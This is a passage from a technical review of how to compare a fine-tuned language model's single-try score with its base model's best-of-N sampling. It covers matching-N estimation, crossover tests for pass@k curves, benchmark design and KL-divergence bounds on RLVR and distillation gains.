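If a model leaves a share f of the problems unsolved at k = n, the only safe conclusion about a larger k is that it leaves between f^(k/n) and f unsolved. Suppose the base model has solved 60% of the problems at n = 64 and the fine-tuned model scores 70% on one try. At k = 128 the base model will have solved between 60% and 84%. The lower limit on failures means that it cannot reach 70% before k = 85, so the matching N is at least 85, with no upper limit. These figures treat the 60% as exact; Singh and Singh also give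 a version that allows for a finite number of problems. A paper with these results should either report only that the matching N is "more than 64" or draw more samples.

### Reading off the matching N

The matching N is the smallest k at which the base model's estimated pass@k reaches the fine-tuned model's pass@1. The estimated curve never falls as k rises, so it stays at or above that level for all larger k.

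In the earlier three-problem example, the matching N was 8, and interpolating between the scores at k = 7 and k = 8 gives 7.7. The fractional value is useful for comparing several models or averaging over benchmarks, although an actual number of samples must be whole.

Interpolation matters more for published curves, which often show only k = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The horizontal axis should then be logarithmic, so that each doubling of k takes up the same width. On a linear axis running to 256, matching N values of 2 and 8 would be hard to tell apart, though the second means four times as many attempts. If the target score lies some fraction of the way between two neighbouring scores, interpolation puts the logarithm of the matching N the same fraction of the way between the logarithms of their k values.

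The accuracy of interpolation depends on how closely the measured points are spaced. In Zhang and colleagues' AIME case, interpolating between 10.00% at k = 1 and 30.00% at k = 16 puts the 19.32% target at about k = 3.6, with no measurement in between. Each extra attempt adds no more to pass@k than the one before it, so with k on a linear scale, the true curve must lie on or above a straight line between the two points. That line reaches 19.33% at k = 8, so the matching N on those problems is between 2 and 8, compared with the range of 2 to 16 that follows from the scores alone.

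### An interval for the matching N

A different set of problems from the same source would give a somewhat different matching N. The bootstrap estimates how different by treating the available problems as a small population and drawing new test sets from it:

1. From the m problems in the benchmark, draw m at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each problem drawn, take the counts of both models.
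3. Recompute the base model's curve and the fine-tuned model's pass@1, and find the matching N.
4. If the base model's curve never reaches the target, record the result as "more than n".
5. Repeat a few thousand times, sort the results, and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%.

Step 2 keeps the two models' counts together because a draw with many hard problems lowers both models' scores, and much of the change cancels. Resampling the models separately would lose this cancellation and make the interval too wide. Holding the fine-tuned model's score fixed would ignore its uncertainty. This mistake is common because the horizontal line on the plot makes the score look exact.

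Step 4 ensures that a failure to match shows in the interval. The more conventional delta method uses the slope of the curve to convert vertical uncertainty into horizontal uncertainty, and always returns a finite interval. Yang tested it on a closely related quantity, the k at which a base model overtakes a trained one. In simulations where the base model never overtook the trained one, the delta method's intervals contained the right answer (infinity) 0% of the time. A likelihood-based method that allowed unbounded intervals had around 95% coverage.

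Even a correct interval for the matching N can be very wide, usually because the base model's curve is flat near the fine-tuned model's score. Suppose the gap between the curve and that score is uncertain by 3 points either way, and the best estimate of the matching N is 8. If the curve gains 10 points with every doubling of k, an error of 3 points moves the estimate by about a third of a doubling, and the interval runs from roughly 6.5 to 10. If the curve gains 2 points per doubling, the same error moves the estimate by one and a half doublings, and the interval runs from about 3 to 23. At 1 point per doubling, it runs from 1 to 64.

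A flat curve means that most of the remaining problems are either nearly always solved or so hard that a few extra attempts rarely help. Drawing more samples from each then barely narrows the interval. Adding problems of the useful difficulty described earlier makes the curve steeper near the matching N, and adding problems of any difficulty reduces the vertical uncertainty. Small benchmarks have few problems of useful difficulty and large vertical uncertainty. With the 30 problems in one year of AIME, each problem changes the score by 3.3 points, and the standard error of a score near 50% can be as much as 9 points.

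### Testing whether two curves really cross

To find the matching N, we compare the base model at N samples with the fine-tuned model at one. The dispute over RLVR is mostly about comparing both models at the same number of samples, k. Many papers plot the two sampling curves, find that the trained model leads at small k but trails at large k, and conclude that training narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. The gap at large k is often only one or two points, in the noisiest part of the plot.

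Yang treats a crossover as a claim about the whole curve and checks it with a single test, because error bars at each k are not enough to establish one. Comparing the curves at many values of k makes it more likely that a gap will appear somewhere by chance. A long run of points on the same side can also be weaker evidence than it looks, because neighbouring points come from the same samples. One lucky response can raise the base model's estimate over the whole right-hand side of the plot.

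At each k, the difference curve equals the trained model's estimated pass@k minus the base model's, averaged over the problems both models attempted. The spread of the per-problem differences gives a standard error at each k. Comparing the models problem by problem removes the variation that comes from some problems being harder for both.

Yang then simulates what noise alone would do to this curve. Subtracting the average from each problem's differences leaves a curve that shows how that problem departs from the rest. Yang multiplies each problem's entire curve by its own random number, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and combines the results over all problems into one artificial noise curve. Yang repeats this 4,000 times.

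Each problem gets one multiplier for all values of k, because if the base model does better on a problem at k = 60, it will almost certainly do better at k = 61. Drawing a new multiplier at each k would lose this correlation. Bonferroni's correction, the usual one for multiple tests, also ignores it and so becomes much too strict. In simulations designed to resemble one of the real comparisons, the shared multipliers gave a false alarm in 5.2% of cases, close to the intended 5%, and detected a real loss in 22%, compared with 1.5% and 11% for Bonferroni's correction.

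Each artificial curve has a largest departure from zero across all k, measured in standard errors. The band extends above and below the measured difference curve by the number of standard errors that 95% of these largest departures stay within. In one of the main comparisons this was about 2.55, compared with the 1.96 used for a single point. The band is called simultaneous because it should contain the whole true curve 95% of the time.

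Yang accepts a crossover only if the entire band is above zero at some k and entirely below zero at some larger k. Both conditions are needed to support the claim that training exchanges breadth for reliability. A model that training had only made worse would trail its base model at every k, and one that matched its base model at small k but trailed at larger k would have lost performance without gaining any at small k.

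The band also shows how precisely the crossover can be located. When DeepScaleR-1.5B and its base model both made 128 attempts at each of 1,060 competition problems, the trained model's lead fell from 7.6 points at k = 1 to 1.0 at k = 10, where the band still just excluded zero. The difference was −1.2 points at k = 61, the first k at which the whole band was below zero. So the trained model first falls behind between k = 11 and k = 61. This range is wide because the curve moves by little more than two points across it, while the band extends about one point in each direction. A matching N can be uncertain for the same reason.

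### Nine public models, re-examined

Yang applied the test to nine public RLVR models at token limits of 3k to 16k, using the same 1,000 problems as the token-limit experiment, half of them from MATH-500. Yue and colleagues had used four of these models, the SimpleRL-Zoo models built on Qwen2.5-7B, 14B and 32B and on Llama-3.1-8B, to argue that RLVR mainly sharpens existing abilities. The p-value in the table comes from a simpler, one-sided test of whether the trained model is behind at any k. A small value means noise alone would rarely produce such a shortfall.

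| Trained model | Token limit | Samples per problem | First k at which it trails | p-value for a loss | Crossover criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 16k | 256 | 27 | 0.029 | not met |
| ProRL-1.5B | 16k | 256 | 56 | 0.20 | not met |
| LUFFY-1.5B | 3k | 128 | none | >0.99 | not met |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | 8k | 128 | none | >0.99 | not met |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8k | 128 | none | >0.99 | not met |
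| SimpleRL-Zoo, Qwen2.5-7B | 8k | 128 | 25 | 0.017 | narrowly met |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, Qwen2.5-14B | 8k | 128 | 34 | 0.15 | not met |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, Qwen2.5-32B | 8k | 128 | 34 | 0.050 | not met |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, Llama-3.1-8B | 8k | 128 | 74 | 0.41 | not met |

Six of the nine pairs of curves visibly cross, but only the Qwen2.5-7B pair met the criterion for a crossover. Its band was below zero from k = 114 onwards, by less than a tenth of a point.

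Even that result was not significant after correction for the number of models tested. Holm's method, a standard correction, compares the smallest p-value in a group of tests with 0.05 divided by the number of tests. Yang treated the four models from Yue and colleagues' paper as one group and the other five as a second. The p-value for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.017, above the first group's threshold of 0.0125, and the p-value for DeepScaleR was 0.029, above the second group's threshold of 0.01.

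The crossovers may still be real, because a test with 1,000 problems can easily miss a loss of one or two points. Yang estimated that, if ProRL's true loss was about the size the data suggested, the test had a 21% chance of detecting it. The audit does weaken a common kind of evidence, since a visible crossing at these sample sizes and token limits does not establish that the base model solves more problems at large k.

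### The same test with fewer distortions

The 32k-token test on 1,060 fresh competition problems, already mentioned for DeepScaleR, gives a cleaner result. Yang fixed the analysis plan before sampling and ran the test on four trained models. Two share a 1.5-billion-parameter base model, and the other two share a 7-billion-parameter one.

| Trained model | Base pass@1 | Trained pass@1 | Difference at k = 128 (points) | Trained model first falls behind | Crossover |
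|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 60% | 68% | −2.0 | between k = 11 and 61 | supported |
| ProRL-1.5B | 60% | 72% | −2.1 | between k = 12 and 63 | supported |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 74% | 80% | +0.8 | not observed | none |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 74% | 78% | −0.1 | loss not established | unsupported |

Both 1.5B models showed a crossover, with p-values (0.0027 and 0.0022) that remained significant after correction. Yang repeated the DeepScaleR calculation with 20 sets of random multipliers, and it supported the crossover every time. The 633 problems from OlympiadBench met the criterion on their own. The 358 from Gaokao-2023-EN, a set based on Chinese university entrance exams, showed a visible crossover but did not meet it. So at least for these two models, the base model solves more of the problems than the fine-tuned model when both get 128 attempts. The difference is small. DeepScaleR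 loses 2.0 points at 128 attempts, a net loss of 21 problems out of 1,060, but gains 7.6 points on a single attempt.

Neither 7B model showed a statistically supported loss relative to its base model. AceReason-Nemotron-7B's point estimates stayed ahead at every k up to 128, although the uncertainty band for its lead excluded zero only up to k = 33. Skywork-OR1-7B fell below its base model from k = 15, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.66). The token limit cut off 7.6% of Skywork-OR1-7B's responses and 2.8% of its base model's, which would tend to make the fine-tuned model look worse.

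Two models of each size are too few to show that size explains the contrast. The models also differ in training data and length of training, and the 7B base model started from a higher score, which left less room for either model to pull ahead at large k. The results do show that reinforcement learning on long chains of thought doesn't always produce a measurable crossover within 128 samples.

### More problems or more samples?

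The difference curve is uncertain for two reasons. Training improves performance on some problems more than others, so the average depends on which problems are in the test, and the counts for each problem are noisy. An evaluator with a fixed amount of computing can use it to test more problems or to draw more samples per problem. More samples per problem reduce only the noise in the counts, while more problems reduce both kinds of variation, because the whole variance is divided by the number of problems.

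Yang measured the effect by simulating evaluations from models fitted to the 16k results. Every design in the table uses about 1.02 million responses, counting both the base and trained models. The entries are the test's power, the probability that it detects a real loss, at the strict significance threshold of 0.01.

| Problems | Samples per problem | Power, DeepScaleR | Power, ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|
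| 8,000 | 64 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| 4,000 | 128 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 2,000 | 256 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 512 | 0.49 | 0.11 |

For DeepScaleR, moving from 1,000 problems with 512 samples each to 4,000 problems with 128 samples each raises the power from 0.49 to 0.88 with the same total number of samples. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the power rises from 0.75 to 0.97. Moving to 8,000 problems gives no further gain.

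The ProRL column shows that adding problems helps little when each problem has too few samples. ProRL's curve crossed its base model's only at about k = 56, so 64 samples per problem barely reach the region where a loss exists, and testing even 8,000 problems that way is almost useless. The best of the four designs uses 256 samples per problem. Yang therefore recommends choosing enough samples to cover the largest k of interest, then using the remaining responses to add problems. Detecting ProRL's loss with a power of at least 0.80 at the 0.05 threshold would take 8,000 problems with 256 samples each, or 4.1 million responses.

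A small matching N takes much less compute to measure than a large one. If a pilot run puts N near 8, drawing 32 or 64 samples per problem from the base model covers the relevant part of the curve with some margin. The fine-tuned model needs only a pass@1 estimate, which takes a handful of samples per problem. The remaining compute can be spent on more problems of useful difficulty.

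## A worked case: fine-tuning that matched the best of 2 to 16 samples

In February 2025, Li and colleagues ran this comparison on their fine-tuned models, including Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had improved from 47.6% to 60.3% on OlympiadBench after training on 17,000 DeepSeek-R1 chains of thought. They drew 128 samples per problem from the model before fine-tuning and used an oracle verifier to pick the best. They reported that fine-tuning did about as well as the best of 2 to 16 samples.

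The comparison takes up only a few paragraphs of a paper about how little training a model needs to learn to write long chains of thought, so it omits many details. The paper's other experiments supply some of them.

### The result and the weak case

The result is a range because it covers several student models (models trained on another model's output), and Li and colleagues plotted the curves without stating a matching N for each. We learn little from the lower end, because if training improves a model's score at all, its matching N is at least 2. The substantive finding is that 16 samples were enough to match fine-tuning.

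Llama-3.1-8B, the weak case, stayed under 10% with eight samples and gained little from training. Li and colleagues saw a similar trend in Gemma2-27B-it and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They inferred that models that gain more from repeated sampling also gain more from fine-tuning, and suggested that both gains depend partly on abilities the model already has. They did not claim that training added nothing.

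Llama's result fits that inference, but it also shows that the matching N can be small just because training barely moved the score. The base model then needs only a few samples to catch up, whether or not it has any latent ability. A matching N of 4 is therefore much weaker evidence of latent ability after a gain of 2 points than after a gain of 13.

The paper appeared again in the proceedings of a language-processing conference in November 2025, as *Language Models Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025). The best-of-N passage is nearly unchanged, but this version gives each student's average score before and after training, which makes the link between ability and gains look weaker.

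| Student model | Average before | Average after | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.3% | 12.3% | 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 33.6% | 37.6% | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 36.5% | 41.0% | 4.5 |
| Gemma2-27B-it | 25.6% | 33.0% | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Base | 34.1% | 63.1% | 29.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 52.5% | 57.0% | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 54.1% | 74.5% | 20.4 |

Llama had by far the lowest starting score, yet it gained more than four of the other six models did. The two 14B models differ only in their earlier training, but the pretrained one gained 29.0 points and the instruction-tuned one gained 4.5. Some of the low starting scores probably reflect trouble with the answer format, which training would fix quickly. These gains and scores are averages over several benchmarks, so they don't contradict the OlympiadBench curves, but they are a reason not to conclude much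 from a trend across a few models.

### What the training traces had to contain

Two other sets of experiments bear more directly on whether training taught the model new mathematics. The first used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Earlier research had found that LoRA does much worse than full fine-tuning when a model must absorb a lot of knowledge, but Li and colleagues found almost no difference between the two methods. With 7,000 traces from another reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, full fine-tuning reached 57.3% on OlympiadBench and LoRA reached 57.2%. They concluded that long reasoning may depend less on acquiring knowledge than on learning how to structure the reasoning.

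That seems plausible, though the LoRA result is weaker evidence than it first appears. The added weights were "fewer than 5%" of the model's 32 billion parameters, which could be nearly 1.6 billion. An update of that size could hold a fair amount of mathematics.

The experiments on damaged traces are more informative. Li and colleagues took 4,618 QwQ traces that correctly solved math problems, corrupted them in various ways and trained a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each corrupted version. They also trained one copy on a similar number of QwQ traces with wrong final answers, and another on ordinary short solutions.

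| Training examples | OlympiadBench | Average of four maths benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (the base model) | 47.6% | 54.2% |
| Correct traces | 58.5% | 66.3% |
| Traces with wrong answers | 56.1% | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits randomised | 54.8% | 62.0% |
| All digits randomised | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 49.1% | 56.1% |
| All steps swapped for steps from other traces | 41.1% | 44.5% |
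| Short solutions | 36.4% | 43.8% |

(The paper prints the base model's average as 56.7%, but its four scores average 54.2%.)

Training on traces with wrong answers raised the OlympiadBench score by 8.5 points, compared with 10.9 for traces with correct answers. Shuffling the steps removed most of the gain, even though each step was still sound. A model probably could not learn much new mathematics from text in which most of the digits are random, so these results favour the view that the base model already had most of the mathematics it needed. They also make it unlikely that memorised answers explain the gain. Memorisation was a concern because the olympiad problems used for training came from a large public collection, and the exclusions that Li and colleagues describe cover AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 but not OlympiadBench.

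Some of the traces labelled wrong may have been right. *Bespoke-Stratos*, which describes how Bespoke Labs made the 17,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces, reports a fault in the Berkeley group's data pipeline for its earlier model, Sky-T1. The pipeline discarded many correct mathematics solutions because its program often failed to extract their final answers. When Bespoke Labs used a language model for this check instead, the share retained rose from 25% to 73%. If Li and colleagues drew their wrong-answer traces from such rejects, some of them were probably right. The fault may have affected them less, since the Sky-T1 pipeline reformatted QwQ's traces before checking them. The result with randomised digits doesn't depend on the answer checker, and it supports the same conclusion.

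The later version states all this more cautiously. It drops the February subtitle, "Structure, not content, is what matters!", and calls structure "a key" to learning. According to a new limitations section, most of the conclusions come from small training sets and may not hold for distillation at DeepSeek's scale.

### What uneven difficulty does to the matching N

If all OlympiadBench problems were equally hard for the base model, every attempt would succeed with probability 0.476. Two attempts would both fail with probability 0.524², or 0.275, so the best of two would score 72.5%, far above the fine-tuned model's 60.3%. So if the matching N for this model is more than 2, the problems must differ greatly in difficulty.

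On a problem with success rate p, a second sample raises the chance of solving it by p(1 − p), the probability that the first attempt fails and the second succeeds. The average p is 0.476, so if two samples are not enough to reach 60.3%, p(1 − p) must average less than 0.127 across the benchmark. The standard deviation of p across problems must then be above 0.35. The maximum possible is 0.50, for a model that always solves 47.6% of the problems and never solves the rest.

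The plot in the later version also suggests that the problems varied widely in difficulty. The highest value marked on its scale for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is 75%, so the curve presumably ended below 80%, which would mean the model failed to solve at least a fifth of the problems in 128 attempts. If the problems had been equally difficult, it would have solved all of them.

This matters because a base model that needs 2 samples to match fine-tuning is quite different from one that needs 16. Each row below is an invented benchmark on which the base model scores 47.6% with one sample and 60.3% at the stated N.

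| Matching N | Always solved | Sometimes solved | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22% | 51% (1 attempt in 2) | 27% |
| 8 | 45% | 27% (1 attempt in 10) | 28% |
| 16 | 46% | 25% (1 attempt in 20) | 29% |

If training changed only the problems in the middle group, a matching N of 2 would mean that it raised the success rate on them from 50% to 75%, a moderate improvement in reliability. A matching N of 16 would mean that it raised the rate from 5% to 56%. The range "2 to 16 samples" covers both cases, though most people would hesitate to say that a model with a 5% success rate on a problem "can" already solve it.

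These calculations assume that the base model also averages 47.6% at the settings used for the 128 samples. The narrow top-p discussed earlier may have caused some of the unevenness by pushing success rates towards 0 or 1.

The matching N also has no error bar, and training was a single run, according to the later version. If the true matching N was 8, the base model's score rose by an average of 4.2 points with each doubling of N from 1 to 8. At that rate, a second training run that scored two points higher would have put the matching N at about 11.

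### A stronger teacher

DeepSeek-R1 is much better at math than the student model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Bespoke Labs lists R1's score on AIME 2024 as 79.8%, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 16.7% in Li and colleagues' tests. The R1 traces used for fine-tuning had also passed a filter for correct answers. They could therefore have contained things the student would not have produced alone.

The damaged traces suggest that the student copied little mathematics from the teacher, but it did copy the structure of the reasoning. Li and colleagues counted phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which models usually write when they check their work or try another approach. On OlympiadBench, the base model averaged 0.01 of these phrases per response before training on the 4,618 correct QwQ traces and 97 afterward.

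The phrases are not essential, because training on traces without them still gave 54.4%. They mark a habit of checking, backtracking and starting again that the base model rarely showed. A best-of-N comparison cannot show whether that habit was latent, because the verifier checks only final answers. The base model may have reached the same answers through short, direct solutions that happened to be correct. The match is therefore evidence that the base model could reach those answers, but little evidence about whether it could already reason at length.

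### Which models, and which problems

Li and colleagues claim the result for "all student models", but the caption to their best-of-N plot names only Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Their later version has panels for four students: Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Gemma2-27B-it and Llama-3.1-8B. The other three students in that version have no curve. The most interesting omission is Qwen2.5-14B-Base, which gained the most from training.

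Neither version reports which problems the models solved. Two systems that each solve 60.3% of a benchmark could have as little as 20.6% of it in common, so in principle the fine-tuned model could have solved problems making up 39.7% of the benchmark that the base model missed in all N attempts. An overlap that small is very unlikely, since both models would solve most of the easy problems. Still, nothing published rules out a sizeable group of newly solved problems, offset by others that only the base model solved.

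### Counting tokens instead of tries

A single try from the fine-tuned model is a much bigger effort than one from the base model. Li and colleagues give average response lengths for the model trained on correct QwQ traces:

| Benchmark | Base model (tokens) | Fine-tuned model (tokens) | Short responses per long one |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 684 | 3,972 | 5.8 |
| AMC23 | 728 | 5,037 | 6.9 |
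| OlympiadBench | 1,275 | 8,616 | 6.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 825 | 15,902 | 19.3 |

On OlympiadBench, one long response used about as many tokens as seven short ones. The base model therefore reached the same score with about the same amount of text if the matching N was 7, less than a third as much if it was 2, and 2.4 times as much if it was 16.

The ratio is approximate for this case. It comes from a model that scored 58.5% after training on 4,618 QwQ traces, and the model trained on 17,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces may have produced more or fewer tokens. An appendix to the paper lists 7,234 tokens for what looks like the same QwQ set-up, which would lower the ratio to 5.7.

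Counting this way suggests that training may have taught the model to make repeated attempts inside a single response. A long response full of checks and fresh starts may amount to several attempts in a row, which would roughly explain a matching N of around 7. But the fine-tuned model had to choose which attempt to trust, while an oracle chose for the base model. The fine-tuned model is therefore still ahead when both use the same number of tokens and get the same score.

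In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) tested how much a reasoning model's performance depends on long responses. They made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, another model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, skip its long reasoning by starting each response with a note that the thinking was finished. On OlympiadBench, they drew several of these shorter answers and chose between them without an answer key, using a vote weighted by the model's own confidence. This scored 55.8%, against 54.1% for a single full-length response, so for that model and benchmark, several short attempts could replace one long one.

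Length explains less of the gain on other benchmarks. Ma and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the base model in Li and colleagues' study. When each model had up to 16 attempts, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct closed the gap with the distilled model on OlympiadBench but stayed well behind on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and a programming benchmark, even when the distilled model skipped its long reasoning. This is not a strict before-and-after comparison, because Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is a close relative of the distilled model's starting point, not the exact checkpoint. Still, training had evidently changed more than the number of tokens, and OlympiadBench is one of the benchmarks where repeated sampling makes up the difference most easily.

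*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found a similar split when it gave reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts the same token budget. Their pass@k was comparable on MATH-500, but the reasoning models led on AIME 2024 and by more on AIME 2025. The paper doesn't settle whether this is because harder problems need reasoning that doesn't fit in short attempts or because the newer problems leaked less into training data. Li and colleagues report best-of-N results only for OlympiadBench, not for AIME 2024, where their fine-tuned model gained the most (from 16.7% to 56.7%). A comparison there with equal tokens would give the base model about nineteen attempts per problem.

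## What a match at small N supports

Suppose the base model's best of eight samples equals the fine-tuned model's score on a single try. It is tempting to conclude that training only made an existing ability reliable. The argument behind that conclusion runs as follows:

1. Within N attempts, the base model produces passing answers on as large a share of the problems as the fine-tuned model solves in one.
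2. Those answers reflect reasoning.
3. The fine-tuned model gains on the same problems.
4. So training could have raised the score by making existing solutions more likely.

The sampling curve establishes only premise 1. Someone still has to check whether the correct answers came from correct reasoning and whether the two models solve the same problems. Even if both checks succeed, the conclusion is only about what training *could* have done. Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that the reasoning abilities of current RLVR models come from the base model and are bounded by it. This conclusion needs other evidence because it is about what training *did*.

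### Why a small N matters

A match at N = 1,000 satisfies premise 1 just as well as a match at N = 8, but the smaller N makes the argument stronger because training would have had less to change.

We can quantify this by treating the procedure of drawing N samples and keeping the best one as a new model, and measuring its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model. For each response drawn from the new model, we divide its probability under the new model by its probability under the base model and take the natural logarithm. The divergence is the average of these logarithms over many responses, measured in nats. A response that is twice as probable under the new model contributes 0.69 nats.

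The kept response is one of N draws, so selection can make a response at most N times as probable, and the divergence can't exceed ln N. For N above 1 it is always lower, because only the best responses become N times as probable. If responses are individually rare and no two have the same score, a response that scores higher than a fraction u of the others becomes N·u^(N−1) times as probable. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the kept responses gives a divergence of ln N − (N−1)/N.

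This formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, although many papers have used it as the exact value. In their counterexample, a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and 1 is the better answer. Selection can at most double the probability of a 1, so the divergence never passes 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases.

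| N | Upper bound on the divergence (nats) | Equivalent increase in probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 1.2 times |
| 16 | 1.84 | 6.3 times |
| 128 | 3.86 | 47 times |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 3,700 times |

Pass-or-fail problems resemble the counterexample, since all the passing responses tie. Suppose the base model solves a problem with probability p, and a new model gives only the passing responses, in their original proportions. Each becomes 1/p times as probable, so the divergence is −ln p. Beirami and colleagues derive the same figure for a procedure that resamples until an answer passes. That takes 1/p attempts on average, so the divergence is the logarithm of the average number of attempts.

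No other model that always passes is closer to the base model, as Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows. Dymetman also gives the smallest divergence at which any model can reach a success rate μ on the problem:

μ ln(μ/p) + (1 − μ) ln((1 − μ)/(1 − p))

Oracle best-of-N achieves this minimum for whatever success rate it reaches, because it leaves the odds among passing responses unchanged, and likewise among failing ones. For the three Codex problems used earlier, where the matching N was 8, the formula gives:

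| Base success rate | Success rate with best of 8 | Divergence of best-of-8 (nats) | Divergence needed to always succeed (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.000 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.17 | 0.775 | 0.88 | 1.77 |
| 0.005 | 0.039 | 0.05 | 5.30 |

The average divergence of best-of-8 is about 0.34 nats, well below the general bound of 1.20. The divergence on the hard problem is tiny only because eight samples hardly help there. A fine-tuned model that reached the same overall score by always solving the hard problem would diverge from the base model by at least 5.3 nats on that problem, and the matching N would still be 8. This is why the argument needs premise 3.

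The divergence is useful for comparing one N with another, but there is no value below which an ability counts as already present. Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 samples per problem from Pythia-160M, a tiny model with no plausible command of competition mathematics. Even that many samples corresponds to a divergence of at most 8.2 nats, which is only a few hundredths of a nat per token over a solution of several hundred tokens.

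### What training could have done and what it did

In one idealised kind of reinforcement learning, a gain that could have come from selecting among the base model's responses did come from that. Many RLVR methods subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the model's KL divergence from the base model. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) sets out a known result about the optimal solution under such a penalty. That solution multiplies the base model's probability for each response by a factor that depends only on the reward, so two correct responses keep the same odds relative to each other. As the penalty weakens, the solution approaches the base model with its incorrect responses filtered out, which is what an oracle would produce by selecting correct responses from unlimited samples.

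Real training departs from this. A neural network may be unable to represent the filtered distribution, and Dymetman built a toy case to show what can happen then. The task is to write three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, with the first equal to the last. Nine of the 27 possible strings are correct, and the base model writes a correct string about 35% of the time. The trained model could look only at the previous symbol when choosing the next, so it could not see the first symbol when choosing the last. As the penalty weakened, it put 63% of its probability on the string 000, then 97%, and finally 99.6%. The filtered model would have given about 49% to the six correct strings that mix two symbols, but the trained model ended up giving them almost none.

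*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) likewise attributes RLVR's loss of variety to an objective that favours concentrating on some correct answers over covering all of them. This loss does little to weaken the argument about latent ability, since a model that settles on one of the base model's solutions is still using a solution the base model had.

A more serious gap is that the filtering result applies only to problems on which the model receives rewards. The model receives none on test problems, so any gain there comes from generalisation, which the theorem doesn't describe.

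Comparing the two models' token probabilities gives direct evidence. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) examined the positions where a model trained with RLVR differed most from its base model, and measured how probable the trained model's most probable token had been before training. That earlier probability was below 0.01 for only about 5% of these tokens under DAPO, a training method designed to encourage exploration, and for almost none under another recipe, SimpleRL. So training mostly promoted tokens that were already plausible.

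That fits the latent-ability view, but a solution can be very improbable even when each of its tokens is plausible. If a solution needs 20 particular choices and the base model makes each with probability 0.3, it will make all of them about once in 29 billion attempts.

No theorem equates distillation with filtering the base model's responses, and in the worked case the fine-tuned model evidently moved further from the base model than selection required. At most 1% of the base model's OlympiadBench responses contained a phrase such as "Wait", which became common after training on QwQ traces. If 95% of the fine-tuned model's responses contain at least one such phrase, that change alone implies a divergence of at least 4.2 nats. Best-of-16 sampling diverges from the base model by at most 1.84 nats, and best-of-128 by less than 3.9. Selecting among the base model's answers could have produced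 the reported score, but this kind of training did something different.

### What the oracle contributes

Oracle best-of-N uses the correct answers to select among its samples, while the fine-tuned model has to succeed without them. Similarly, someone with sixteen keys can open a locked door within sixteen tries if they can tell when a key works, but choosing the right key on the first try takes some knowledge of locks. Going from a random choice to the right one every time is a divergence of ln 16, or 2.77 nats, whether the right key is obvious from its shape or looks like all the others. The divergence measures how much a model has to change, but not how hard it is to learn the right change.

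A fine-tuned model that matches the oracle's score must therefore have learned something about which lines of reasoning to pursue on problems it has never seen. That may be a new ability, even if the base model could have written every solution the fine-tuned model writes.

Picking the correct answer from several attempts is hard. *The Majority is not always right* (Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways to get one answer from eight attempts by Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model. The table shows the results for AIME 2025.

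| How the final answer is chosen | Score | Share of the oracle's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 35.7% | none |
| 72-billion-parameter reward model picks one | 40.4% | 18% |
| Qwen3-1.7B reads all eight and writes an answer | 44.9% | 36% |
| Majority vote | 45.9% | 40% |
| Same, after reinforcement learning for that job | 50.0% | 56% |
| Oracle | 61.4% | 100% |

The "same" in the fifth row is Qwen3-1.7B reading all eight attempts. Training it for this job raised its score on all four contests that Zhao and colleagues tried, by 3.8 to 7.1 points. The model may also repair or combine attempts, so these gains don't purely measure selection. Reinforcement learning can thus improve selection, and a best-of-N comparison with an oracle gives the base model perfect selection without training.

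How much that is worth depends on N. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derived the success rate when a fallible verifier accepts some samples and the system submits one of those at random. Let a be the probability that a sample is both correct and accepted, and s the probability that it is accepted at all. The success rate with N samples is

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one sample, and a/s is the share of accepted samples that are right. The system's chance of answering correctly can't exceed a/s, however many samples it draws. If the base model solves a problem on 10% of attempts, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, then a is 0.09, s is 0.18, and the limit is 50%.

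| N | Fallible verifier | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 19% |
| 8 | 40% | 57% |
| 32 | 50% | 97% |

The oracle adds only three points with two samples but nearly doubles the score with 32. A match at small N therefore depends less on perfect selection, which is another reason to take it more seriously than a match at large N.

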